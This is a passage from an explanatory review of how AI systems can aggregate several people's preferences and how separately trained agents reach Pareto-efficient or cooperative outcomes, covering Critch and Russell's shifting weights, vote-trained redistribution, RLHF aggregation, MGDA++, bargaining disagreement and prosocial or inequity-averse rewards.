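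The choice of units can change which plan the system chooses. Tripling the numbers for the second person's payoffs changes the plans to (10, 0), (6, 9) and (4, 12). A system that maximises the sum then chooses the third plan instead of the first, and a maximin system chooses the second instead of the third. The Nash product still selects the second, because every plan's product triples.

One common fix is to rescale each person's payoffs so that the worst available plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. With the original payoffs, the rescaled sums are 1, 1.08 and 1, so the system chooses (6, 3). If the designer adds a fourth plan that gives both people nothing, the first person's scale changes, even though nobody wants the new plan. The sums for the original plans become 1, 1.35 and 1.4, and the system switches to (4, 4). Rescaling also gives someone with a mild preference as much say as someone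 whose livelihood depends on the result.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider several other ways to measure well-being, each of which assumes part of the answer. The person trade-off method compares benefits by finding how many people would have to receive a small one to match one person receiving a large one, which assumes that benefits to different people add up. The time trade-off method measures a state of health by how many years in it are worth one year in a better state, which rules out the possibility that extra years matter less as life gets longer. Counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice gives more weight to people with finer perception.

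Harsanyi thought that a planner who satisfies his assumptions has to act as if comparisons between people's utilities made sense, even without the facts to support them. He may be right, but a developer still has to choose specific numbers for those comparisons, and the people who lose as a result can reasonably ask how the numbers were chosen.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when they do not, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, set out the result more fully. In their setup, two principals with different utility functions and different beliefs about how the world behaves choose one policy for a shared system before it starts work. Pareto efficiency is judged by the utility each principal expects under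 their own beliefs.

Any efficient policy maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] for some pair of weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The subscript on E shows whose beliefs the expectation uses. Suppose the weights are equal and the system will first see whether it rains. A gives rain a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. A's expected utility is 0.9 times what A expects if it rains plus 0.1 times what A expects if it stays dry, and B's splits in the same way with 0.3 and 0.7. The part of the total that concerns rain is therefore

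0.5 × 0.9 × E_A[U_A | rain] + 0.5 × 0.3 × E_B[U_B | rain].

Once it rains, the system can affect only this part, and A's interests count three times as much as B's. Dividing 0.45 and 0.15 by their total gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it stays dry, the same calculation gives 0.05 and 0.35, or weights of 0.125 and 0.875.

The general rule applies this step to every observation. At step i, after a history hᵢ of observations o and actions a, the system chooses the action that maximises

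w_A · P_A(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E_A[U_A | hᵢ, aᵢ] + w_B · P_B(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E_B[U_B | hᵢ, aᵢ].

P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to the system's observations so far, given its actions. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient exactly when it follows this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights. Designers calculate the policy backwards from the last step, because the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. If A and B start with the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

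Both people accept the deal in the rain example because each expects to come out ahead. A expects to hold a weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.6875, and B expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also 0.6875. If the system divides a budget in proportion to the weights, each expects to receive almost 69% of it instead of half. (The rule prescribes this division when each person's utility is the logarithm of their share.) They can't both be right, and if the true chance of rain is 0.6, each will hold a weight of 0.5 on average.

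In Critch and Russell's example, a system divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the system gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. No system that keeps the weights on their preferences fixed after seeing the cake can give both of them an expectation of 27.

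The theorem assumes that:

- the task has a fixed number of steps;
- the system remembers everything it has seen and done;
- it can choose at random between whole policies at the start;
- the principals know which policy they are adopting;
- they know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If Alice thought Bob had seen evidence she lacked, she would want to change her prediction before agreeing to any bet on it.

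### Problems with shifting weights

Someone who predicts badly can lose nearly all influence. Suppose A and B keep the same forecasts for ten days and treat each day as independent, and it rains on three of the days, as B would expect. A's weight falls from 0.5 to less than 0.0001. The system would almost ignore A's wishes on every subject, including those unrelated to the weather. A would lose less influence if A's beliefs allowed for learning from each day's weather, but the rule has no floor that protects a person's basic interests.

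Critch points out that the system behaves as if a hidden coin flip had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose goals are the right ones to pursue. It therefore treats rain as evidence about whose goals to serve. The principals agreed to this in advance, but one who has lost the bet has an incentive to back out. Critch and Russell say that the approach depends on the principals remaining willing to uphold the contract.

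An outsider might not want Alice and Bob to make the bet. In the cake example, the bet always produces a total utility of 30, and sharing always produces 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses an example from 2004 in which two people agree to fight a duel because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should win. One response is to respect unanimous preferences only when people's beliefs about the choice agree. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a restriction of this kind, which would allow a planner to share the cake. The restriction doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people with different private information can hold the same belief and still not know what they would learn by pooling that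 information.

In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) proved that a planner who keeps the unrestricted Pareto principle has to ignore at least one person unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible. A slight difference in beliefs is enough to force this, and the result holds even if the planner is unsure which probabilities to use. Critch and Russell's system avoids the problem because it doesn't apply a single set of beliefs to everyone's interests. Its shifting weights therefore seem less like a design choice than a requirement for honouring every deal the principals would agree to.

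The principals may also lie. In the rain example, suppose A claims a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. A would then get 73% of the budget after rain instead of 75%, but 22% after a dry day instead of 12.5%. With logarithmic utility, A expects to do better by lying, given A's true beliefs. Critch lists this as an open problem and adds that a principal could exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. Earlier theory gives little hope of a complete solution. According to *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), Bahel and Sprumont showed in 2020 that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a rule that rewards honesty and respects unanimity must let a single person decide in each possible state of the world.

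The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves only the first principal is Pareto-efficient, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. The rule also doesn't guarantee each side as much as it could get alone. This matters because Critch hoped that shared control would be attractive enough to keep developers or nations from racing to build separate systems. MIRI, the research institute where he worked, suggested in its summary of the paper that parties might trade some control for information, but said it was unclear how. Both papers are theoretical and include no experiments with trained systems.

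### A rule trained to win votes

A system can avoid measuring utilities by letting people vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to share out money in a way that most players would vote for. Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the version. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule returned it to the players.

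If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 coins, although the group as a whole gains 0.6. This makes the game a social dilemma. Under equal sharing, contributions fell over time. Returning 1.6 coins to the contributor for each coin contributed removes the dilemma but leaves the players' starting inequality in place.

Training with real people at every step would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. They assumed these simulated players would vote for the rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins, and this relative payoff was the best predictor of real votes. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. Finally, new groups of people played under the trained rule and a rival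 rule, in varying order, and voted for the one to use in a paid bonus game.

| Rival | How the rival shared the fund | Votes cast | Share for the trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
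| Rule trained on "rational" simulated players | Mostly to the poorer players when starting amounts were unequal | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | As each referee chose, with £2 for every vote won | 244 | 62.4% |

The trained rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less. It also returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. The human referees responded less to contributions, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had been generous.

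The trained rule did not always lead. When the richest player started with 10 coins and the others with 2, it received 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, with no reliable difference between them. When everyone started with the same amount, it did about as well as the rule trained on "rational" players, who were simulated to maximise only their own earnings. Under unequal starting amounts, the rule trained on rational players took so much from the richest player that this player stopped contributing, and the poorer majority ended up worse off too. The simulated players were a poor guide to what real people would do.

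A majority vote counts everyone equally, however much they stand to gain or lose. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes could therefore let a majority impose its preferences on a minority. They consider this less serious in their game, where the minority was the richest player, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. The richest player also had bargaining power that many minorities lack, since the others lost money when that player stopped contributing. A minority with nothing the majority needs could do much worse under a rule trained this way.

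Voting does not remove the incentive to misreport either. In this experiment players had no reason to vote strategically, because each rule's chance of being used in the bonus game equalled its share of the group's votes. But Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design* that people who know their behaviour will train a future rule may change how they play to influence it. Researchers also have to decide whose votes to collect. The 2022 participants were crowdworkers in the UK and the US.

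### Language models with many users

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to maximise the predicted reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has adopted a rule for combining their preferences without openly choosing it.

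That hidden rule can differ from a sum of utilities. Suppose six people in ten prefer answer X by 2 units and the other four prefer answer Y by 5. Y has the larger total, 20 to 12. But each comparison records only which answer someone chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Even under the standard statistical model, in which people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, X would win about 53% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model would score it higher.

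*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to motivate training on the sum of users' utilities. The theorem does not fit exactly, because it concerns utilities over gambles, while the paper's utilities are over definite answers. Other researchers have made the choice of welfare function explicit. In 2024, Zhong and co-authors learned a separate reward for each party and trained one policy to maximise the sum, the Nash product or the smallest of these rewards. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which describes that work, applies a welfare function earlier, to decide how to allocate limited human feedback.

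MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin version of RLHF, learns a reward model for each group of users and trains the language model for whichever group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) found that it performs poorly when that group is a minority, which is when the group most needs protection. A likely reason is that a small group supplies few comparisons, so a reward model trained only on them is unreliable. Their alternative also learns from traits that groups share, and it improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%.

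## Can separately trained agents settle on a Pareto-efficient outcome?

When each person or company has an agent that learns separately, nobody can choose one welfare function for all of them. The agents can then miss a Pareto-efficient outcome because they fail to find an outcome that all of them would prefer, or because they disagree over which of several efficient outcomes to choose. Researchers have made more progress on the first problem, mostly by letting agents share information during training.

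### Failing to find the outcome that everyone prefers

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. Unlike in the earlier version, a hare here is worth 3 whatever the partner does.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium when both hunt stag or both hunt hare, but only the first outcome is Pareto-efficient. If the column agent hunts stag with probability q, the row agent can expect 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when q is above 0.75. An untrained agent picks its actions roughly at random, so q starts at about 0.5 and stag is worth only about 2. Each agent therefore learns to hunt hare, which makes stag even less attractive to its partner, and both end up with 3 instead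 of 4.

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a learning method for this problem. Actor-critic methods train one neural network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate the returns that follow (the critic). Pareto Actor-Critic repeats four steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies and record what happens.
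2. For each action an agent could take, its critic finds the combination of other agents' actions that would give this agent the highest return.
3. The agent's actor shifts towards the actions with the best returns, on the assumption that the others will play those combinations.
4. The critic corrects its estimates using the rewards the agent received, plus its best-case estimate of what comes later.

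A standard method scores agent i's action aᵢ by averaging the critic's estimate of the agent's return, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ under their current policies. Pareto Actor-Critic instead uses the maximum of Qᵢ over all the actions the others could take. In the Stag Hunt, this makes stag worth 4 and hare 3, regardless of how often the partner hunts hare, so both agents learn to hunt stag.

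This optimism is justified only in no-conflict games, where any joint policy that gives one agent its highest return does the same for every other agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets its highest return by defecting while the other cooperates. An optimistic agent expects its partner to cooperate whichever action it takes itself, so it compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and defects. Both agents reason this way, and each gets 1.

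Christianos and colleagues compared the method with seven others, over five training runs, in games where agents lose reward if they try to coordinate and fail.

| Game | Cost of failing to coordinate | Pareto Actor-Critic | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, with two or three agents | The best outcome pays 11, but a near miss can cost 30 | Found the best outcome | Two standard actor-critic methods settled for a worse one |
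| Penalty | Two outcomes pay 10, but mixing them up costs 100 | Settled on one of the two | An optimistic method without a separate actor sometimes mixed them up |
| Boulder Push | Pushing the boulder alone costs 0.1 | Highest return | Two methods learned the task less reliably |
| Foraging, two agents | A failed attempt costs 0.6 | Well above 0 | None of the seven got much above 0 |
| Foraging, three agents | A failed attempt costs 0.6 | Close to the maximum of 1 | The best of the seven got about 0.6 |

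The agents in all of these games share one reward. Christianos and colleagues also tested the method on all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two players, two actions and separate rewards, and it found the efficient equilibrium in every run. However, 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium, and two simpler methods had trouble with only three games, all of which resemble the Stag Hunt.

The method needs a lot of computation for large groups because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. Christianos and colleagues offer a version that reduces the computation by estimating values for pairs of agents, but it missed the best outcome in three-agent Climbing, probably because that outcome depends on the actions of all three agents together.

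The agents are also only partly separate. Each acts alone after training, but during training its critic receives the full state and every agent's actions. If an agent trained this way met a hare hunter from another developer, it would hunt stag and get 0.

### Updates that help every agent

Optimism cannot help an agent whose actions don't affect its own reward. *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2024) gives an example in which each agent's choice affects only the other's payoff.

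| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In this game, each agent's payoff depends only on what the other agent does. If both play A, each gets the most it can, and no other outcome is Pareto-efficient. But neither agent can change its own payoff, so its gradient is zero and it learns nothing. Every pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, including the one where both get 0, and telling each agent what the other will do doesn't change this. Le and Ta conclude that any method in which agents optimise only their own rewards can end in an inefficient outcome.

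Selfish agents can still reach an efficient outcome under stricter conditions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a method that trains agents one after another, in an order where no agent's costs depend on agents trained later. If each agent finds the single policy that is best for itself, the result is Pareto-efficient. Any change to the first agent's policy would hurt that agent. With that policy fixed, any change to the second agent's policy would hurt the second agent, and so on. The group's total cost may still be higher than necessary. Le and Ta's game meets neither condition, since each agent depends on the other and has no single best policy.

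Le and Ta's remedy is to have agents consider everyone's rewards during training, using multiple-gradient descent, an existing method for problems with several objectives. As *PMGDA* (2024) explains, this method looks for a change that improves all the objectives at once and stops when there is none. Let gᵢ be the gradient of agent i's return with respect to all the agents' parameters. The update goes in the direction

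d = Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ,

where the weights λᵢ are not negative, add up to 1, and make d as short as possible. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) describes the same idea as making the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible.

Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defect. The row agent's payoff changes at a rate of −1 as it cooperates more and 4 as its partner does, so its gradient is (−1, 4). The column agent's is (4, −1). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients weights them equally and gives d = (1.5, 1.5), so both agents cooperate more, and each payoff rises at a rate of −1 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 4.5. Repeated updates lead to full mutual cooperation. If the row agent started by always cooperating and the column agent by always defecting, the method would stop immediately, with payoffs of 0 for the row agent and 5 for the column agent, because any change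 would lower the column agent's payoff.

Agents that learn at different speeds cause another problem. Once one agent has mastered its task, its gradient is close to zero. The shortest combination then puts nearly all the weight on that agent, so d almost vanishes and every agent stops learning. The outcome is only weakly Pareto-efficient: no alternative would make every agent better off, but some might help one agent without hurting the rest. Le and Ta's modified method, MGDA++, leaves out agents whose gradients are below a small threshold and combines the others.

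Le and Ta prove that MGDA++ reaches or comes very close to an efficient outcome when there are two objectives and both are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped when written as losses to minimise). Neural-network policies rarely meet that condition, so evidence that the method works on them has to come from experiments. Le and Ta tested it in four small grid worlds, where an agent earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 for each collision. The table gives each agent's average reward over three training runs.

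| World | What the agents face | Independent learning | Multiple-gradient descent | MGDA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | The second agent can open a door for the first but gains nothing by it | 0, 0 | 9.9, −6.9 | 10, 0 |
| Dead End | Three other agents can block the first agent's path | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −14.4, −13.9, −14.7 | 3.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two Corridors | Each agent can reach its goal alone, but the second has further to go | 9.9, 9.9 | 10, −1.1 | 10, 10 |
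| Two Rooms | The first agent must free the second, which can then return the favour | 6.5, 0 | 10, −17.7 | 10, 9.8 |

MGDA++ does best where one agent has to help another. Ordinary multiple-gradient descent does worse than independent learning in Two Corridors, because the second agent stops learning when the first one finishes. Even MGDA++ has a weak result in Dead End, where its average of 3.3 and the spread Le and Ta report are what one success in three runs would produce.

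Rival developers would find the method hard to use. Each agent's update depends on the others' rewards, which a company may not want to reveal and could misreport. The method also stops at whichever efficient outcome it reaches first. Unlike agents that train together, agents from different developers may therefore end up at different outcomes.

### Disagreeing about which outcome is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that train separately and then meet. It focuses on bargaining problems, which are games with several Pareto-efficient equilibria where the parties disagree about which is best. In its simplest example, two people want to attend a concert together but must choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

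| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three of the welfare functions discussed earlier favour different outcomes. The sum favours Bach (5 to 4), and maximin favours Stravinsky (2 to 1). The Nash product favours tossing a coin that both can see, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If a row agent trained on the sum meets a column agent trained on maximin, they go to different concerts and get nothing, although neither is selfish. If the payoffs were symmetric (3 and 2 at one concert, 2 and 3 at the other), every impartial standard would favour the coin toss, so Stastny and colleagues concentrate on asymmetric games.

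The experiments used four games. Two were ordinary social dilemmas, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The other two were bargaining problems, the repeated concert game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified Coin Game, the players must step on some coins together to collect them, and these shared coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. The players' combined payoff is highest if they take only shared coins, but it is fairer if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a coin it can collect alone.

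Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods, LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat. LOLA is an opponent-shaping method. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a pair of policies to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from those policies. The researchers trained some of the tit-for-tat agents on the sum of rewards and others on the sum minus a penalty for inequality. They then compared play between agents from the same training run (self-play) with play between agents from different runs (cross-play).

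In the two ordinary dilemmas, agents from different runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones. The next table gives the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two standards.

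| First agent's standard | Second agent uses the sum | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one pairing but 0.92 when they swapped standards. A likely explanation is that punishment starts only when the disadvantaged player is the one that cares about inequality. That player takes a coin of its own to even things out, and its partner mistakes this for defection and punishes it. When the advantaged player is the one that cares, its partner never takes the extra coins, so there is nothing to punish.

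The evidence from LOLA is less clear in this game because nearly all its runs produced fairly equal outcomes, so Stastny and colleagues had few real disagreements to test. In the concert game, however, separately trained LOLA agents settled on different concerts and often failed to coordinate.

### Adapting to a partner's standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts more than one welfare function. It starts with one and watches its partner. If the partner seems to be following another welfare function on the agent's list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the worst pairing in the table, this raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second agent adapts and to 0.91 if the first does.

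An adaptable agent gives way to a stubborn partner. In the concert game, a row agent that insists on Bach gets 4 with an adaptable partner, compared with about 3 if both adapt and settle on each concert half the time. A column agent that insists on Stravinsky gets 2 with an adaptable partner, instead of about 1.5. If both insist, both get 0. Choosing which agent to build is therefore a game of Chicken between the developers, in which each does best by building a stubborn agent if the other builds an adaptable one, and both do worst if both build stubborn ones.

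Stastny and colleagues argue that better training can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose the row agent follows an equilibrium policy for Bach and the column agent follows one for Stravinsky. The row agent can get at most 2, the highest payoff available to it against a partner committed to Stravinsky. The column agent can get at most 1, the highest payoff available to it against a partner committed to Bach. Payoffs of 2 and 1 would still be inefficient, because going to Stravinsky together gives 2 and 2. An agent that exceeds its limit against partners with different standards can't be playing an equilibrium policy, so some partner can exploit it.

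These agents also had the advantage of knowing each other's rewards and sharing a correct model of the game. Real agents may lack this advantage, because their principals may hide what they want or disagree about the facts. But these agents couldn't discuss the problem, whereas capable language models in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions often negotiated a truce.

More capable agents might therefore work out how to bargain without special training. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where several of the co-authors worked, accepts that capable agents will often find ways to cooperate, but argues that they can still fail to agree if they make incompatible commitments or misjudge what the other is willing to do. It adds that even if developers align early AI systems, those systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors.

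The Center suggests that developers agree in advance on the standards their agents will use when they bargain. That could prevent a clash between agents, but the developers would first have to settle the same disagreement among themselves.

Another proposal makes failed negotiations less harmful without resolving the disagreement. Caspar Oesterheld developed it into a formal framework called safe Pareto improvements. Suppose one agent always carries out its threats and another never gives in to them. The second agent could adopt an extra goal, such as keeping a harmless button from being pressed, and respond to threats against the button exactly as it would to real ones. If the first agent threatens the button instead of something valuable, a failed negotiation ends with a pressed button and no serious damage. Neither agent has to estimate how future negotiations will go, but each must be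 able to see how the other makes decisions.

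## Does rewarding agents for others' gains reduce destructive competition?

Agents that train separately have less reason to fight if each one's training reward already includes what the others receive. The simplest prosocial reward is

Uᵢ = (1 − a) rᵢ + a rⱼ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, rⱼ is its partner's, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent selfish if a = 0, fully prosocial if a = 0.5, and selfless if a = 1.

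Rewarding agents for others' gains often reduces destructive competition in simple games when every agent is rewarded this way. It is less reliable when a partner is selfish, when everyone is too selfless, or when nobody can compare the payoffs. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used small neural networks trained from scratch, though researchers have since trained language models on summed and moral rewards.

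### How much weight is enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the agent's training reward becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 5a |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5a | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5a > 1, or a > 0.2. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 > 5 − 5a, or a > 0.4. So when a is above 0.4, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The earlier example, in which each agent added 0.8 of its partner's payoff to its own, is equivalent to a = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

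A weight between 0.2 and 0.4 turns the game into Chicken. With a = 0.3, an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 versus 3) and by cooperating with a defector (1.5 versus 1). The gradient for its probability of cooperating is 5a − 1 − q, or 0.5 − q, where q is its partner's probability of cooperating. If one agent starts slightly more cooperative than the other, the difference grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects, so a small weight on others' gains can replace mutual defection with one-sided exploitation.

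When a is above 0.4, a selfish partner learns to defect, which leaves the agent's principal with 0. More training will not correct this, because the exploited agent still earns a higher training reward by cooperating. With a = 0.5, it receives 2.5 for cooperating and would receive 1 for defecting.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider weights of up to 0.5 on the partner's payoff. At or below that level, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only when its partner gains more than the agent loses. At a weight of 0.8, an agent would give up 3 units of payoff to bring its partner 1.

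### When one prosocial agent is enough

In the Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent can also help its own principal. In the version where a hare is always worth 3, a selfish agent hunts stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. A prosocial reward lowers that threshold to 0.75(1 − a). At a = 0.5 the threshold is 0.375, so the agent will hunt stag even with an untrained partner that chooses at random.

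Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player, two-action Stag Hunt, increasing the weight either agent gives to the other's reward widens the range of starting points from which both learn to hunt stag. If one agent's weight is high enough, both learn to hunt stag from any starting point at which they are uncertain about each other.

The required weight can be high. Suppose a prosocial agent meets a selfish one, each initially expects the other to hunt stag half the time, and they revise their expectations equally fast. The selfish agent sees its partner hunting stag and comes to expect stag more, while the prosocial agent sees its partner hunting hare and comes to expect stag less. The selfish agent switches to stag before the prosocial one gives up only if a is above 2/3.

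In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, agents received a reward of 2 for hunting stag together and 1 for foraging, and the penalty for hunting alone varied. Making one agent fully prosocial helped a pair almost as much as making both prosocial. With five agents, the effect depended on who played with whom. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag when the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence when all five played each other.

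Prosocial rewards also failed in a "weak-link" game, where players coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Each player chose an effort level and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. A likely reason for the failure is that when one player makes no effort, extra effort by another benefits nobody, so rewarding agents for others' payoffs gives them no reason to increase their effort.

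Peysakhovich and Lerer then tried games played on a small grid. In one, picking a young plant gave a reward of 1 to the picker, but picking a mature plant gave 2 to both players. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants and learned that waiting brought a larger reward. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt anyone who met it alone. Making one agent prosocial made little difference, because the two agents rarely reached the stag together by chance and so learned to avoid it.

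A developer can have a selfish reason to build a prosocial agent for a Stag Hunt, provided the agent's partners can still learn to hunt stag. If a partner will hunt hare whatever happens, the prosocial agent loses by hunting stag. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the developer has no such reason, because a selfish partner always does better by defecting.

### Guilt and envy

Instead of adding others' payoffs, a designer can penalise unequal ones. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for human behaviour. With N players, agent i's reward is

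Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term lowers the agent's reward when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when others have less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, so an agent with β above 0.4 does better by cooperating too. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. Strong enough guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is stable once both agents expect it. Envy only makes being exploited worse, unless the agent can act on it, such as by punishing the exploiter.

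In longer games, players receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. An agent that gets ahead is penalized at every step until the gap closes, so even a small β can matter. For example, if the totals faded by 5% a step, the penalties from a β of 0.05 would eventually add up to the value of an apple that no other player had matched. The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

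Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games that later researchers also used. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point, and an agent can fire a beam that subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of guilt | Effect of envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Leaving the orchard to clean a polluted river, without which no apples grow | Large gain, with two of the five agents doing much of the cleaning | No gain |
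| Harvest | Leaving some apples unpicked, because new ones grow only near existing ones | Small gain when all five agents had it | Large gain, even when only one agent had it |

Guilt works in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can quickly shrink the gap by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In Harvest, an agent helps others by holding back, but the benefit depends on a constantly changing arrangement of apples, so the guilt penalty is a poor training signal. Envy works in Harvest because an envious agent fines players who take too much while they are doing it. Fining a player in Cleanup does not make cleaning more rewarding.

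Hughes and colleagues supported this explanation by delaying the penalties. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. The timing matters because agents have trouble connecting a selfish act with a shortage of apples much later, and an immediate penalty removes the need to make that connection.

Each method had a serious drawback. Envy preserved the apples in Harvest, but fines used up much of the gain. Guilty agents avoided those losses in Cleanup but were easy to exploit, and cooperation required most of the group to have the same reward function. This is probably partly because the formula compares an agent with each of the others separately. An agent can have less than a free rider but more than someone else, and when it cleans to help the one who has less, the free rider benefits too.

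### Populations with different social preferences

If guilt and envy solve different problems, a group might do better when its members don't all have the same reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an idea from social psychology called Social Value Orientation. It describes how someone prefers to divide rewards as an angle:

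θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

An angle of 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° means it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° means it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ* and a training reward of rᵢ − w|θ* − θ|, where w sets how much a departure from the target reduces the reward.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others each agent's target came from a range around an average. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never recovers once an agent takes its last apple. Equality scores range from 0 to 1.

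| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
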